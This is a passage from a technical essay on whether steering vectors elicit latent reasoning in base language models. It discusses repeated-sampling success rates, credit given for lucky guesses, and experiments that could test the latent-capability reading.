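### Many attempts by the base model

Repeated sampling is another way to see what a base model can do. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

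1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 64, this is about 73%. A base model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may therefore find the answer to most problems given enough attempts. Sinii and colleagues report scores averaged over 8 or 32 attempts, which measure how well the model does on a typical attempt, not how many problems it solves at least once.

Their training method gives a partial answer, since the vectors can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.08% on GSM8K and made 128 attempts per problem, so it averaged about 1.4 successes per problem. With 16 attempts, it would have averaged about 0.2. The first successes must have come from the base model. But each success changes the vectors, and the changed model can then solve problems that the base model couldn't. Reinforcement learning could in principle build up a new skill this way,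 so the early successes don't show whether the base model already had the final skill.

Counting right answers after many tries can also give credit for lucky guesses. If a problem has 100 plausible answers, blind guessing finds the right one within 64 tries almost half the time, so researchers would have to check the working as well as the result.

### Results that would count against a latent skill

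The strongest evidence against the latent-capability reading would be a set of problems that a steered model solves reliably and its base model never solves with valid reasoning. For a fair comparison, the base model would need worked examples in the prompt, a suitable first word for its answer, and thousands of attempts. Venhoff and colleagues deliberately gave their base models only the question in a bare format, while they also told the reasoning models to reason step by step. A better prompt might therefore close some of the gap they closed.

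As another test, researchers could follow Park and colleagues' design and train the same small vector on copies of a language model from different stages of its original training. If the vector worked equally well in a copy that had barely learned arithmetic, the skill would have to come from the vector. If it worked only from a certain stage onwards, and plain prompts began to work later, reasoning would follow the same pattern as the small blue circle.
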